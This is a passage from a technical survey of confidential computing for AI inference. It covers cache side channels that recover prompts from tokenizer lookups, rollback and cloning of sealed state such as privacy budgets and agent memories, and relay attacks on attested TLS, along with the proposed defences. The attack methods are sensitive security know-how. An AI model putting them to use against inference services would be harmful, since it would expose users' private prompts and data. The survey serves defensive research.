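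A tokenizer tries many fragments, such as "le", "ea" and "as" for "Please", before it settles on a token, so the raw trace contains a lot of clutter. For the 500 questions, another language model picked out the prompt. The search for card and Social Security numbers used the raw trace and did not need this step. While the host was watching, tokenizing a question took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3, delays that few users would notice.

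All these figures assume the attacker's map is already correct. The VM also had only one virtual processor, and a busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once would probably give a noisier trace. A model with a secret vocabulary would resist this version of the attack, but companies that fine-tune a public model usually keep its vocabulary.

GPU protection does not hide the tokenizer's lookups, because the VM tokenizes the prompt on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. Hornetz and colleagues argue this from how inference works. They did not test it, since their models ran entirely on the main processor, but the argument is convincing. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would hide its lookups, but Lee and colleagues found that this made tokenization about 630 times slower.

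Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) say on the project's website that the signals they use are specific to Intel, but other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's confidential VMs.

### Attacks on embeddings and answers

Other researchers have recovered text from language models by monitoring the cache, but they did so on machines without a TEE. The attacker in this work is weaker than a hostile host because it runs only an unprivileged program on the same computer.

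*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) targets the embedding table, which has one row for each token. A spy program opens the same model file as the victim, so the two share one copy in memory and the spy can check which rows are in the cache. The spy detects the answer's tokens in order because the model generates them one at a time. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, which scrambles their order, so the researchers trained a language model to restore it. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) also monitors the embedding table, in memory that the CPU and GPU share.

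*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov et al., 2026) targets the table that turns tokens back into text. The spy program runs on the same processor core as the victim but shares only program code with it, not the table, so it can see only which of 64 groups of cache lines the victim used. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 2,000 tokens fall into each group, and a classifier that guessed tokens one by one was right less than 1% of the time. But the tokens have to form sensible sentences, so a trained language model could often work out the text from the sequence of groups.

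| | Gao and colleagues | Adiletta and Sunar | Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE tested? | No | No | No |
| What the attacker observes | Rows of the embedding table in the cache | Rows of the embedding table in the cache | Groups of cache lines used by the detokenizer |
| Result | Average edit distance of 5.2% for answers and 17.3% for prompts | 80 to 90% of a secret access key, up to 40% of English text | 57 to 87% of general chat answers judged successful |

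The last result needs caution because another language model judged the recovered texts. It accepted one about cyanobacteria and fungi, though the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. The main experiments also matched cache measurements to existing texts. In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, the success rate for the openings of answers was 30%, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test.

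These attacks would not work unchanged on a confidential VM, because it does not share its private memory with other programs. But a hostile host can use TDXRay's signals, which do not require shared memory. Hornetz and colleagues say their method could be adapted to steal answers, and the detokenizer is an obvious target. The embedding table would also be exposed if the lookup ran on the main processor, though it normally runs on the GPU when the model fits entirely in GPU memory. If a model represents each token with 4,096 two-byte numbers, one row of the table fills two pages, so the list of pages accessed might be enough to identify the token.

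Turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, would stop the attack that Weiss and colleagues describe, but they estimate it would reduce performance by 25 to 35%. It also would not stop TDXRay, which can check the cache whenever the VM pauses.

### Traffic, shared caches and expert routing

Some leaks do not require access to the server. Many services send each token to the user as soon as the model generates it. Encryption usually preserves a message's length, so if each token travels separately, "You have diabetes" might appear on the network as pieces of 3, 5 and 9 characters, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit that pattern, but a language model can pick the likely ones. Adiletta and Sunar describe earlier research that recovered whole sentences from encrypted connections this way. They also describe work that used response times to infer the number of tokens,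 and from that the language of a translation.

That research was not about TEEs, but a TEE would not prevent the leak, because the messages have to leave it to reach the user. The service could prevent the leak by sending messages of equal size at regular intervals, but this would use more bandwidth and slightly delay some words.

Speculative decoding adds another timing signal. Predictable text arrives in bursts because the large model accepts most of the drafted tokens, while unusual text arrives more slowly. Hornetz and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Nasr, who concluded that someone passively watching the network could learn limited information from response times, such as the topic of a conversation.

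Caching earlier prompts can expose one user's prompt to another. If two prompts start with the same text, the server can reuse the KV cache from the first and answer the second sooner. An attacker can guess how somebody else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply to check it. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the timing difference comes from the program itself. Keeping a separate cache for each user does prevent it, but the server then has to process the same text again for each user.

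Expert routing could reveal more about each token. If a model picks 2 of 8 experts in each of 32 layers, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and 28<sup>32</sup> possible paths for a token, far more than there are tokens in any vocabulary. The real number is much smaller because the choices are related, but even a few layers may distinguish many tokens. Weiss and colleagues report that Ding and others used routing patterns to infer prompts and reconstruct answers. Those attacks relied on the GPU's performance counters or on memory pages that the attacker shared with the model, and they do not appear to have involved a TEE. If a server keeps some experts in main memory to save GPU memory, a TDXRay attacker could probably see which of them it uses.

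### Whether side channels can reveal the weights

Side channels reveal a model's architecture more easily than its weights. The number of layers and the size of each matrix determine how much memory the program reads and in what order. DeepCache, cited by Hornetz and colleagues, used cache behaviour to work out the architecture of neural networks in the cloud. The values in a matrix normally don't affect which addresses the program reads, so a memory trace reveals little about them. Researchers have recovered weights from some neural networks through side channels, including power use and electromagnetic emissions, but an operator needs physical access to measure emissions.

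The size of the weights also protects them from side channels, as it does from theft over the network. A side channel that leaks 1,000 useful bits a second would take about four years to leak a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters.

The key that decrypts the weights is a much better target, because it may have only 256 bits. To measure how well their signals worked, Hornetz and colleagues attacked an old version of the AES cipher that uses lookup tables. Their best method recovered part of the first key byte in all 1,000 attempts, taking about 89 milliseconds each time. OpenSSL, the encryption library they used, disables that version by default because it is known to leak. A model owner therefore has reason to check that the software that decrypts the weights does not use lookup tables.

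### Intel's reply and what it costs to follow

In *TDXRay* (2026), an announcement named after the attack, Intel replied that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's side-channel guidance. The remedy is data-oblivious code, whose memory accesses and timing do not depend on secret data. Programmers have long written cryptographic functions this way, but those functions are short compared with the code of an inference server.

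The simplest oblivious lookup reads the whole table every time and keeps only the entry it needs. This is far too slow for a model like Llama 3.1, whose tokenizer tables have about 408,000 entries, or 6.5 megabytes at 16 bytes each. The tokenizer makes about 15 lookups per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would require reading about 100 gigabytes.

Hornetz and colleagues tried a more efficient data structure, which made lookups 53 to 369 times slower. They considered this acceptable for short prompts because each token still took only microseconds. Lee and colleagues disagreed; in their tests, a similar method made users wait on average about three times as long for the first token of an answer.

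The paper's own system, OTRO, stores the tokenizer's tables in a secret random order and reads each position at most once before reshuffling the tables. If the tokenizer needs an entry it has already read, it takes the entry from a short list that it always scans in full, and also reads an unused dummy position. The host therefore sees one new, random-looking position for every lookup. Shuffling is slow, but the tables never change, so OTRO can keep 26 to 40 copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background.

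Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in a TDX VM with an H100 GPU.

| Measure | Compared with an ordinary tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 2,000-word prompt | 1.8 to 2.1 times as long for three of the four models |
| Wait for the first token, 100,000-word prompt | 2 to 4% shorter for the same three models |
| Wait for the first token, Gemma 3 4B, prompts over 16,000 words | 1.4 to 1.9 times as long |
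| Requests per second on a fully loaded server, Llama 3.1 8B | Within 2% |
| Extra memory for the tokenizer | 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes |

The wait became shorter for long prompts because OTRO tokenizes one part of a prompt while the GPU processes the part before it. An ordinary tokenizer could do the same, so hiding the lookups slows a service somewhat more than this comparison suggests. The slowdown is still small for most services. The wait for a 2,000-word prompt was only about a quarter of a second, and protecting the detokenizer slowed the answer by less than 1%. Gemma 3 4B did worse because the GPU processes such a small model faster than OTRO can reshuffle its tables.

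Intel is therefore right that software can stop the attack on the tokenizer with reasonable overhead. But OTRO hides only the table lookups, so an observer can still see the length of a prompt and possibly the length of each word. Lee and colleagues measured how much an observer could learn from prompt length, using a set of 20,000 real prompts. An observer who has the whole list and knows only a prompt's length in bytes can narrow it down to about 46 candidates on average. Knowing the exact number of lookups as well would cut that to about three, so OTRO makes dummy lookups to hide the exact number. Real attackers rarely have a list that contains the user's prompt, so they would normally learn much less from its length.

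### Whether a whole inference stack can be oblivious

| Part of the stack | How to hide its dependence on the text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and detokenizer | Oblivious tables | Memory, and a delay for short prompts |
| Embedding lookup | Keep the table in GPU memory | Little, if the model fits |
| Expert routing | Run every expert for every token | Four times the expert computation for a model that uses 2 of 8 |
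| Speculative decoding | Switch it off, or release tokens at fixed intervals | Slower answers |
| Caching of earlier prompts | Give each user a separate cache | Repeated computation |
| Prompt and answer length | Pad to a few standard lengths | Wasted computation and bandwidth |
| Image decoders, content filters and agents' tools | Rewrite each one | Unknown, and probably high |

Each of the first six rows has a plausible remedy, but using all of them would mean giving up several of the techniques that make large models affordable. Expert routing may not need a remedy if the experts stay in GPU memory and the host cannot read the GPU's performance counters. The last row is the hardest to fix because agent code is varied and changes often. An agent that searches a database or opens a web page performs actions that depend on the prompt, and an outside database receives the query no matter how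 carefully the agent's code uses memory.

Running the tokenizer on the user's device would also protect it. The device would send encrypted token numbers instead of encrypted text and turn the answer's tokens back into text. The server would then have no tokenizer tables for the host to watch. This would not suit a service that checks the text of prompts for dangerous requests, and the number of tokens would still be visible.

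### Who should fix it

Customers of an AI service cannot rewrite its tokenizer, so Intel's reply in practice makes the company that runs the service responsible for the defence. If that company is also the adversary, as in WhatsApp's Private Processing, users need evidence that the attested software includes the defence. Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025, so large providers have had time to respond.

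Intel could remove much of the problem for everyone. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that the cache treat a VM's data and the host's attempt to read the same address as separate lines, so that the host learns nothing from the attempt. They also suggest letting VMs forbid blocking of their pages, since many never need the features that require it. They did not test either change. Even with both changes, attackers could fill part of the cache with their own data and see what the VM pushes out, unless the hardware reserves part of the cache for each VM.

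TDXRay's code is public, so anyone can repeat the attack against an unmodified tokenizer on a new processor. If the recovered text were no better than a guess, and older cache attacks failed too, Intel would have shown that hardware can solve the problem, and leaving the problem to every programmer would be hard to justify.

Until such a processor exists, providers could measure how much a complete service leaks. Testers would choose two prompts of the same length, send one at random, and record everything the host can observe, including pages, cache lines, message sizes and timing. They would then train a program to guess which prompt was sent. Over 10,000 trials, random guessing would rarely score more than one percentage point away from 50%, so a score of 52% would indicate a leak. A score near 50% would show only that this attack failed. The provider would also need a proof that limits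 what any attacker could learn, like the one Lee and colleagues give for table lookups. Intel's position would be reasonable if providers could prove a low limit for a full service at a price customers accept. If they could do so only for the tokenizer, the remaining leaks would be a flaw that only the chip makers could fix.

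## Old state passed off as current

The operator of an inference service controls its disk, even if the service leaks nothing through its memory accesses. A TEE loses its memory when it stops, so it has to store any data it will need later, such as a user's conversation history or a count of past queries, with the host. The TEE first seals this data by encrypting it and adding an authentication tag, using a key that the host does not have. After a restart, the TEE can check that nobody has altered the data.

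The TEE cannot determine the data's age from its tag, because a file that was genuine yesterday still has a valid tag today. DDRop used a circuit board to exploit a similar gap in live memory, but the operator needs no equipment to put an old file back on a disk.

*The Forking Way* (2024) illustrates the two resulting attacks with a program that starts in state *s*<sub>0</sub> and should process two inputs in order. In a rollback attack, the program processes the first input and saves its new state, *s*<sub>1</sub>. The host then restarts it and supplies *s*<sub>0</sub>, so the program processes the second input as if the first had never arrived. In a forking attack by cloning, the host starts two copies from *s*<sub>0</sub> and gives each copy one input. Each copy saves a valid state that lacks the other's input.

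A system has state continuity if each run continues from the latest state and only one history exists. Sealing provides neither property.

### Ten queries that never run out

Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have a certain condition. A program in a TEE answers with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer to protect individual patients. Each query has a privacy loss, *ε*. Adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. The losses add up, so the hospital sets a limit on the total, called the privacy budget. If each query has an *ε* of 0.1 and the budget is 1, researchers get ten queries.

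A standard method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 14 patients here. A researcher who asks the same question ten times and averages the answers reduces the typical error to 14/√10, or about 4.5 patients.

Now suppose the operator is helping the researcher. It keeps a copy of the sealed file that records ten queries remaining, and restores that copy after every ten queries. After 1,000 rounds the researcher has 10,000 answers, and the error of their average is about 0.14. Rounding to the nearest whole number then almost always gives the exact count. Exact counts for two groups that differ by one person reveal that person's diagnosis. If each restart takes a second, the restarts add about 17 minutes.

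In *Elephants Do Not Forget*, Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on a program in an SGX enclave that held 1,000 records. They stopped the program whenever its budget ran out, then started a new one with the original budget file. SGX did not detect the change, and the error in their estimates fell as they repeated each query. Of the nine earlier differential privacy systems they compared, only one saved its budget to disk, and none protected a saved budget from rollback or forking.

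### The same attack on other limits

An owner who puts a model on a customer's premises might limit the number of queries to make the model harder to imitate. If the program keeps its count on the customer's disk, the customer can restore an old count and exceed the limit.

Revocation has a similar weakness. Suppose a company finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice and adds it to a list of models that the TEE must not load. The TEE could still load the model if the host can supply last week's list, which doesn't include it. Signing the list does not prevent this, because last week's list also has a valid signature.

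Agents save more state than chatbots. Forough and colleagues contrast a model that answers isolated questions with an agent that builds up sensitive information over many sessions, often in storage outside the TEE. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that several such agents can share. The system encrypts memories before storing them in untrusted databases, and seals its keys so that it can recover them after a restart. *MemTrust* reports an overhead of less than 20%.

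Encryption keeps the operator from reading these memories, but does not by itself show that they are current. Suppose a patient tells an agent to stop sharing her records with a former doctor. If the operator restores the previous day's memory, the agent will treat the sharing as still permitted. Memories she has deleted could also return.

### When to save and when to answer

Even with a reliable counter, protecting the hospital's budget depends on the order of the program's steps, because the operator can stop the program between any two of them.

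| What the program does | What happens if the operator stops it partway |
|---|---|
| Answers, then saves the new budget | The researcher has an answer that cost nothing |
| Saves the budget, then answers | The researcher may pay for an answer that never arrives |
| Saves the budget and the query, and recalculates the answer after a restart | Each restart produces an answer with new noise, which the researcher can average |
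| Saves the budget, query and answer, then sends the answer | After a restart, the program sends the same answer again |

ElephantDP, a system by Jin and colleagues, uses the last option. It writes the new state to a file on the host's disk, registers a hash of that state with a trusted service, and only then sends the answer. If it registered the hash first and crashed before writing the file, the system could never restart, because the state can't be reconstructed from the hash. ElephantDP therefore lets a restarted program register a file that is one step ahead of the trusted service.

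*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann et al., 2026) identifies a gap in this design. The operator can let the program calculate an answer, time the calculation, and stop the program before it saves anything. This leaves the budget unchanged, so the operator can repeat the process any number of times. The operator never receives an answer, but it collects timings that may depend on the data.

Researchers tested how much timing can reveal by training models on datasets of about three records, with and without one extra record. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, running time alone was enough to detect the extra record 29% of the time. The models' privacy guarantee, with *ε* = 0.1, should limit that figure to about 0.22%. Such small datasets exaggerate the effect, but the operator could combine measurements from many runs.

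Jin and colleagues excluded side channels from their threat model, so the finding does not contradict their proof. Kirschte and colleagues fix the problem by updating the trusted record before the calculation starts. If the program crashes, it may repeat only the calculation it had already registered, with the same random numbers. They also rewrote the training code so that its timing depends much less on the data.

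### Where to keep the latest version number

All these designs need something outside the host's control that records which state is the latest. The simplest is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only increase. The program increases the counter and puts the new number in the sealed file. If the program later receives a file numbered 6 when the counter is at 7, it does not start.

A counter in one machine's security chip is a single point of failure, and it stays behind when a VM moves to another server. Briongos and colleagues, whose study of cloning appears below, write that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud. A virtual TPM could replace the chip, but a provider that runs it outside the confidential VM could probably restore the TPM's old contents along with the old disk.

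Counter updates can also be too slow. If each update took a tenth of a second, a service that updated the counter for every query could answer at most ten queries a second. The service could instead reserve queries in blocks. After answering 40 queries, it would record 50 as used, then answer the next ten without updating the counter. A crash could waste up to ten queries but would never allow extra ones.

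Memoir, a 2011 design by Parno and colleagues, replaces the number with a hash of everything the program has received. As Kirschte and colleagues explain, the program combines each new input with the previous hash, much as a TPM does with startup files. It stores the result in a security chip, which only has to support reading and writing. If the program crashes after updating the chip but before saving its new state, the host still has the previous state and the last input. The restarted program combines them and checks that the result matches the chip. A different input would give a different hash, so the host cannot use the crash to substitute one. Repeating an input is safe only if the program produces the same result each time, which is why Kirschte and colleagues fix the random numbers in advance.

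*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) distributes rollback protection across several machines, on the grounds that a single platform cannot prevent rollback efficiently. Enclaves on different processors store one another's latest state. Later systems such as Narrator and Nimble (2023) also replicate this state across several TEEs. According to Jin and colleagues, such systems assume that a majority of the machines are running and honest.

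Jin and colleagues modelled their trusted service closely on Nimble's. The service stores the latest state's hash and number, and accepts an update only if the new number is one higher. If the host starts two copies from state 7, both will try to register state 8, but only one can succeed, and the other has to stop before it sends an answer. The service also signs each reply together with a random number from the program, so the host cannot replay an old reply.

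| Defence | What the customer must trust | What happens after a crash | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | The chip that holds it | The program restarts from the latest file, if the design allows for a crash between saving and counting | Does not by itself stop two copies running at once |
| Memoir's hash chain | The chip's small memory | The program repeats its last input | The program must give the same result each time |
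| ROTE | The other processors, and an administrator during setup | The other processors supply the latest record | Enough processors must be reachable |
| ElephantDP, with Narrator | A majority of the TEEs that keep the record | A new TEE loads the latest state and resends the last answer | Queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as without protection |

ElephantDP's relative overhead was lower for complex queries. A language model often takes seconds to write an answer, so one state update per answer would probably add a smaller relative overhead.

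Setting up a distributed service can require further trust. While the machines are forming a group, an attacker could clone them and create two groups, each with its own record. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this, and Narrator relies on a blockchain. If one company runs every machine, it could also restart them all at once, leaving none with the latest record in memory.

Users could instead look for inconsistencies themselves. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that users generally cannot detect these attacks unless they communicate directly with one another. Two hospitals that share an agent could compare the latest version numbers they have seen. Such comparisons would not protect the privacy budget, because the researcher who gains from the attack has no reason to report it.

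### How many applications can be cloned

A program can be safe from rollback and still be open to cloning. If it checks a hardware counter only when it starts, the host can start two copies at the same time, and the saved file will match the counter for both. The copies can then serve different users until one saves a new state. Attestation does not reveal this, because two enclaves with the same code on the same machine have the same identity.

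*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) examined 72 SGX applications for this weakness, and *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account. The sample came from two public lists and left out libraries, frameworks and projects without adequate documentation. An application counted as vulnerable only if an attacker could gain something beyond interrupting the service.

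| Finding | Applications |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable to cloning | 14 of 72, or 19% |
| Vulnerable despite using a counter against rollback | 3 of the 14 |
| Vulnerable although they save no state | 7 of the 14 |
| Vulnerable databases and similar stores | 9 of 14, or 64% |
| Vulnerable machine-learning applications | 0 of 7 |

Databases were vulnerable because an attacker can send users to different copies, so one user never sees another's changes. Two other vulnerable applications mix many users' traffic to hide who sent each request. If the operator gives each group of users a separate copy, each user's traffic is mixed with that of fewer people, which makes the sender easier to identify.

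Most of these results come from reading documents and code, not from running attacks. But the researchers did run a cloning attack on BI-SGX, an open-source application they consider ready for production. Others had found BI-SGX vulnerable to rollback and proposed a counter as the fix. The cloning attack worked against the version with the counter.

The sample is mostly research projects, so 19% is a poor estimate for commercial services. The study may also understate the share exposed to rollback in a cloud. Its table lists 15 applications as safe because they use a hardware counter, which Briongos and colleagues say SGX lacks there.

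CloneBuster uses a cache side channel to let an enclave detect copies of itself. Each enclave repeatedly fills certain parts of the processor's cache and measures how quickly it can read its data back. Copies of the same program use the same parts, so they push out each other's data, and the slower reads reveal that another copy is running. CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4% and added about 800 lines of code. It requires no outside service, but an application still needs a counter to prevent rollback.

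### Snapshots and copies of confidential VMs

AMD's Reverse Map Table stops a hypervisor from restoring old memory in a running VM, but it does not protect the VM's disk. Clouds routinely snapshot disks for backup, so a hostile provider can attach an old snapshot to a newly started VM. The VM will still pass attestation because its code is genuine.

Cloning may also be harder to detect with confidential VMs than with SGX. An SGX sealing key works on only one machine, so every clone that can read the sealed data has to run on that machine, where CloneBuster can use the shared cache to detect it. A confidential VM often gets its disk key from a key-release service, which may give the same key to any VM with the right measurement. The provider could therefore run two copies on different servers that share no cache.

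The key-release service could prevent this by allowing only one copy at a time. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) takes a similar approach for enclaves, on the reasoning that an attacker who cannot start extra copies cannot fork the application. But it is hard for the service to know when the old copy has stopped. The service could grant permission for ten minutes at a time, but the VM would have to stop itself when the permission expired, using a clock that the host cannot slow down.

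Live migration needs the same care because the source and destination servers both hold the VM's state for a time. The firmware has to ensure that only one of them continues running the VM, and any counter in the source server's hardware has to be replaced.

These protections also make it harder to run existing applications unchanged, which is an advantage of confidential VMs. The VM can detect that its disk is old, but only the application can determine whether it must record a change before sending an answer.

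### What to do when the counter service fails

If a program cannot reach the service that holds the latest version number, it has to stop or risk using old data. The operator can cause such an outage by blocking the network. Jin and colleagues therefore promise crash recovery for ElephantDP only when the server is honest. A hostile server can stop the system but cannot obtain extra answers.

Adding machines reduces the risk of an outage, but protecting against rollback offsets some of that benefit. Suppose five TEEs keep the record, each update must reach three of them, and a restarting program asks three for the latest number. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the program should receive the latest number. But if that shared member has itself restarted from old data, the program may receive only old numbers.

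Requiring four of the five TEEs to store each update solves this. Any group of four shares at least two members with any group of three, so one of them can be out of date without causing harm. But updates now stop when two TEEs fail, rather than three.

The right choice depends on what the state protects. The hospital's query service should stop, because nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis. An agent that cannot confirm its memory is current can still answer general questions, as long as it does not act on stored permissions.

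Strict rollback protection can also block legitimate repairs. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, note that operators sometimes need to restore an earlier state after corruption or a configuration mistake. Systems that never accept an earlier state treat this as an attack. Their framework, Rebound, allows a rollback if a policy authorises it. For the hospital, a sensible policy would allow an administrator to restore damaged patient records but never to return the privacy budget to an earlier value.

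### When an AI service can avoid the problem

A service that loads fixed weights, answers a prompt and keeps no record of it has little state to roll back. Providers also normally run many copies of such a service to handle large numbers of users. If users want to continue a conversation, their devices can store the history and send it with each new prompt. The host then has no old conversation to restore, although long histories mean more data to send and process.

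The service may still depend on state stored elsewhere. It needs a current list of approved models, and the key-release service needs its latest policy. If the host could restore an old policy, it might get the key for an image with a known flaw. Query limits also need a shared record, since each new copy would otherwise start counting from zero. The seven vulnerable applications that save nothing to disk show that a program can be safe from rollback and still be open to cloning.

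### What platform support would settle it

Chip makers or cloud providers could offer every confidential VM a protected record of its latest state. The record would need to accept only the next version, so that two copies of the VM could not both continue. It would also have to survive restarts and follow the VM during migration. The provider could run it for convenience, but customers who regard the provider as hostile would need a version that the provider cannot reset, such as one spread across several independent companies.

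Testers could check such a service with the hospital example by setting a limit of ten queries, then stopping the VM after every step, restoring every earlier disk snapshot, and starting several copies at once. They would repeat the test during a migration and while some of the machines that keep the record were down. The service would pass if nobody received an eleventh answer and the VM could still recover after an accidental crash. The testers should also publish how long each update takes and how many machines can fail before the service stops, because a customer running an agent all day needs those figures as much as the security result.

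## What attestation proves and how the guarantee is misread

An attestation report covers much less than customers often assume. A VM restarted from an old disk and a server with a probe on its memory can both pass attestation, and the report is accurate in both cases.

### What each field shows

If the signature is valid and the customer checks every field, they can conclude that a key certified by the manufacturer signed a statement that a TEE started with specific code in a specific mode.

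| Field | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | A key that the manufacturer certified signed the report | Whether somebody has stolen that key |
| Processor model and number | Which chip the report describes | Who owns the chip and where it is |
| Firmware versions | Which security fixes the platform has | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
| Mode and settings | Confidential mode was on and debugging was off | Whether the software inside is secure |
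| Measurement | Which code and settings the host loaded at the start | What that code does, and what it loads later |
| Report data | Software in the TEE supplied this value | Who else knows any secret linked to it |

The customer needs the whole set of checks. ANSSI notes that if the customer doesn't check the code, a valid report shows only that some TEE produced it.

Intel's original SGX fixed an enclave's memory layout at startup, but its successor and confidential VMs let software add memory pages later, and the startup measurement does not cover those pages. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a practitioner's essay from Unmitigated Risk, warns that a report does not show that the machine is still in the same state five minutes later. Requesting a new report helps only if the VM also records what it loads while running, because the startup measurement never changes.

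The report data is a field that the software in the TEE fills in, often with the hash of a public key so that customers can encrypt secrets to that TEE. AMD's firmware signs the field without interpreting it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the signature therefore does not show how the software made the key or whether anyone else has a copy. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. A key made from such numbers might be guessable, yet the report would look normal. They do not claim that anyone has broken a connection this way.

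An attestation report doesn't include the machine's location or the names of the people who can open it. A chip number helps only if the customer has a list of trusted chips. Participants at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, have asked how customers would get such a list.

In *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, Suzaki (2026) found that attestation showed a processor in confidential mode on every cloud he examined. But coverage of the virtual TPM varied, and he could not establish whether secure boot was on or the storage was encrypted.

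### Diversion to another machine

Before sending a secret, a customer also has to know that the TEE described in the report is the computer at the other end of the connection. TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, normally identifies that computer's owner. During its opening handshake, the server presents a certificate for its name and signs with the matching private key. "Attested TLS" adds attestation to this process.

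*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two protocols that add attestation to TLS, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard. In both, the server sends attestation evidence in place of the certificate and signs with a temporary key. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any other TEE running the same software.

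Suppose a hospital sends records to a model company's TEE in a guarded data centre. An attacker needs only one compromised TEE, located anywhere, to intercept them. The attacker can run the company's public image on a server at home, with an interposer on its memory, and divert the hospital's connection to that server. The hospital sends its records because the measurement matches.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically. It proposes proving that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. That would stop the attack on the hospital, but the organisation would still have to protect its machines from software attacks such as Fabricked.

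Checking the server's ordinary certificate would also help if the certificate and the attestation evidence belong to the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that both can be valid yet belong to different machines.

### Relayed reports and the seven bindings

In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's machine, which need not be a TEE. The attacker gets a genuine report from a genuine TEE and forwards it to the client. To prevent this, the report data has to tie the report to one connection.

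In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven values that a server could include when it sends its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches for ways an attacker could intercept, replay and combine messages, and found relay attacks on all seven.

| Value in the report data | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS greeting | Meta's Private Processing, original specification |
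| Random number the client chose for attestation | No product named |
| "Early exporter", a value calculated from the client's greeting | No product named |
| Server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation number and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation number and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium test implementation, Meta's updated specification |
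| Attestation number, server's public key and early exporter | A version of the draft IETF standard |

A random number from the client does not stop a relay attack, because the attacker can forward it to the genuine TEE and return the resulting report. Including the server's public key in the report makes the attack harder, since the attacker also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. But if that key leaks, the attacker can sign the handshake and attach the genuine TEE's report.

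None of the seven values depends on a secret that only the client and the server share. A small example shows why such a secret would help. In TLS, each end picks a secret number *s* and sends the other a public number, which in this example is the remainder when 5<sup>*s*</sup> is divided by 23. Each end then raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder on division by 23.

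| | Secret | Public number | Result of combining with the attacker's public number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 4 | 4 | 10<sup>4</sup> gives 18 |
| Attacker | 3 | 10 | |
| Genuine TEE | 7 | 17 | 10<sup>7</sup> gives 14 |

The attacker now has two connections, one with the shared secret 18 and one with 14. If the TEE's report data depended on 14, the client would reject the report because it expects a value based on 18. Real connections use numbers far too large to guess.

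The researchers' fix for attestation during the handshake ties the report to keys that protect the handshake, but not to the later keys that encrypt the customer's data. They doubt that anything sent during the handshake can do more. They recommend attesting immediately afterwards, before the client sends any secrets.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the replies

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covers only Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. It describes a relay attack in which the attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key, for example through physical access or a side channel. No patch existed when NVD published the entry. SC Media treated diversion and relay as one flaw and wrongly linked CVE-2026-33697 to Meta and Edgeless Systems.

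OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity as 7.5 out of 10 and the attack as complex. An attacker who can extract the key has already partly broken the TEE. But a TLS key is a small target, and stealing it would let the attacker intercept everything the client sends over the diverted connection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and their co-authors compare this score with Fabricked's 5.9 and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence because different organisations assigned the scores and TEE.fail has no score.

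*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem in February and set out a plan to address it. In August, Cocos AI disclosed two more flaws, each with a severity score of 9.1. One could make its software accept an AMD attestation report with empty report data, so nothing tied the report to the connection.

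Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks in July. Privasys, another vendor, published one in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. The researchers' timeline does not name Meta as having acknowledged the problem, and in September they still considered Meta's service and Contrast vulnerable. Trail of Bits had reviewed the WhatsApp service without formal methods and had not found the problem.

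The Consortium's test implementation was archived in July, and the draft IETF standard was withdrawn by its authors a day later. Sardar and colleagues say the draft standard's successor is also vulnerable. Their document is an individual draft, not an IETF position, and Sardar co-wrote a competing proposal that performs attestation after the handshake. But both underlying papers passed peer review.

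Writing for the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw is in one way of binding attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. The evidence supports him, although he also uses the point to promote his company's design.

### Common misreadings

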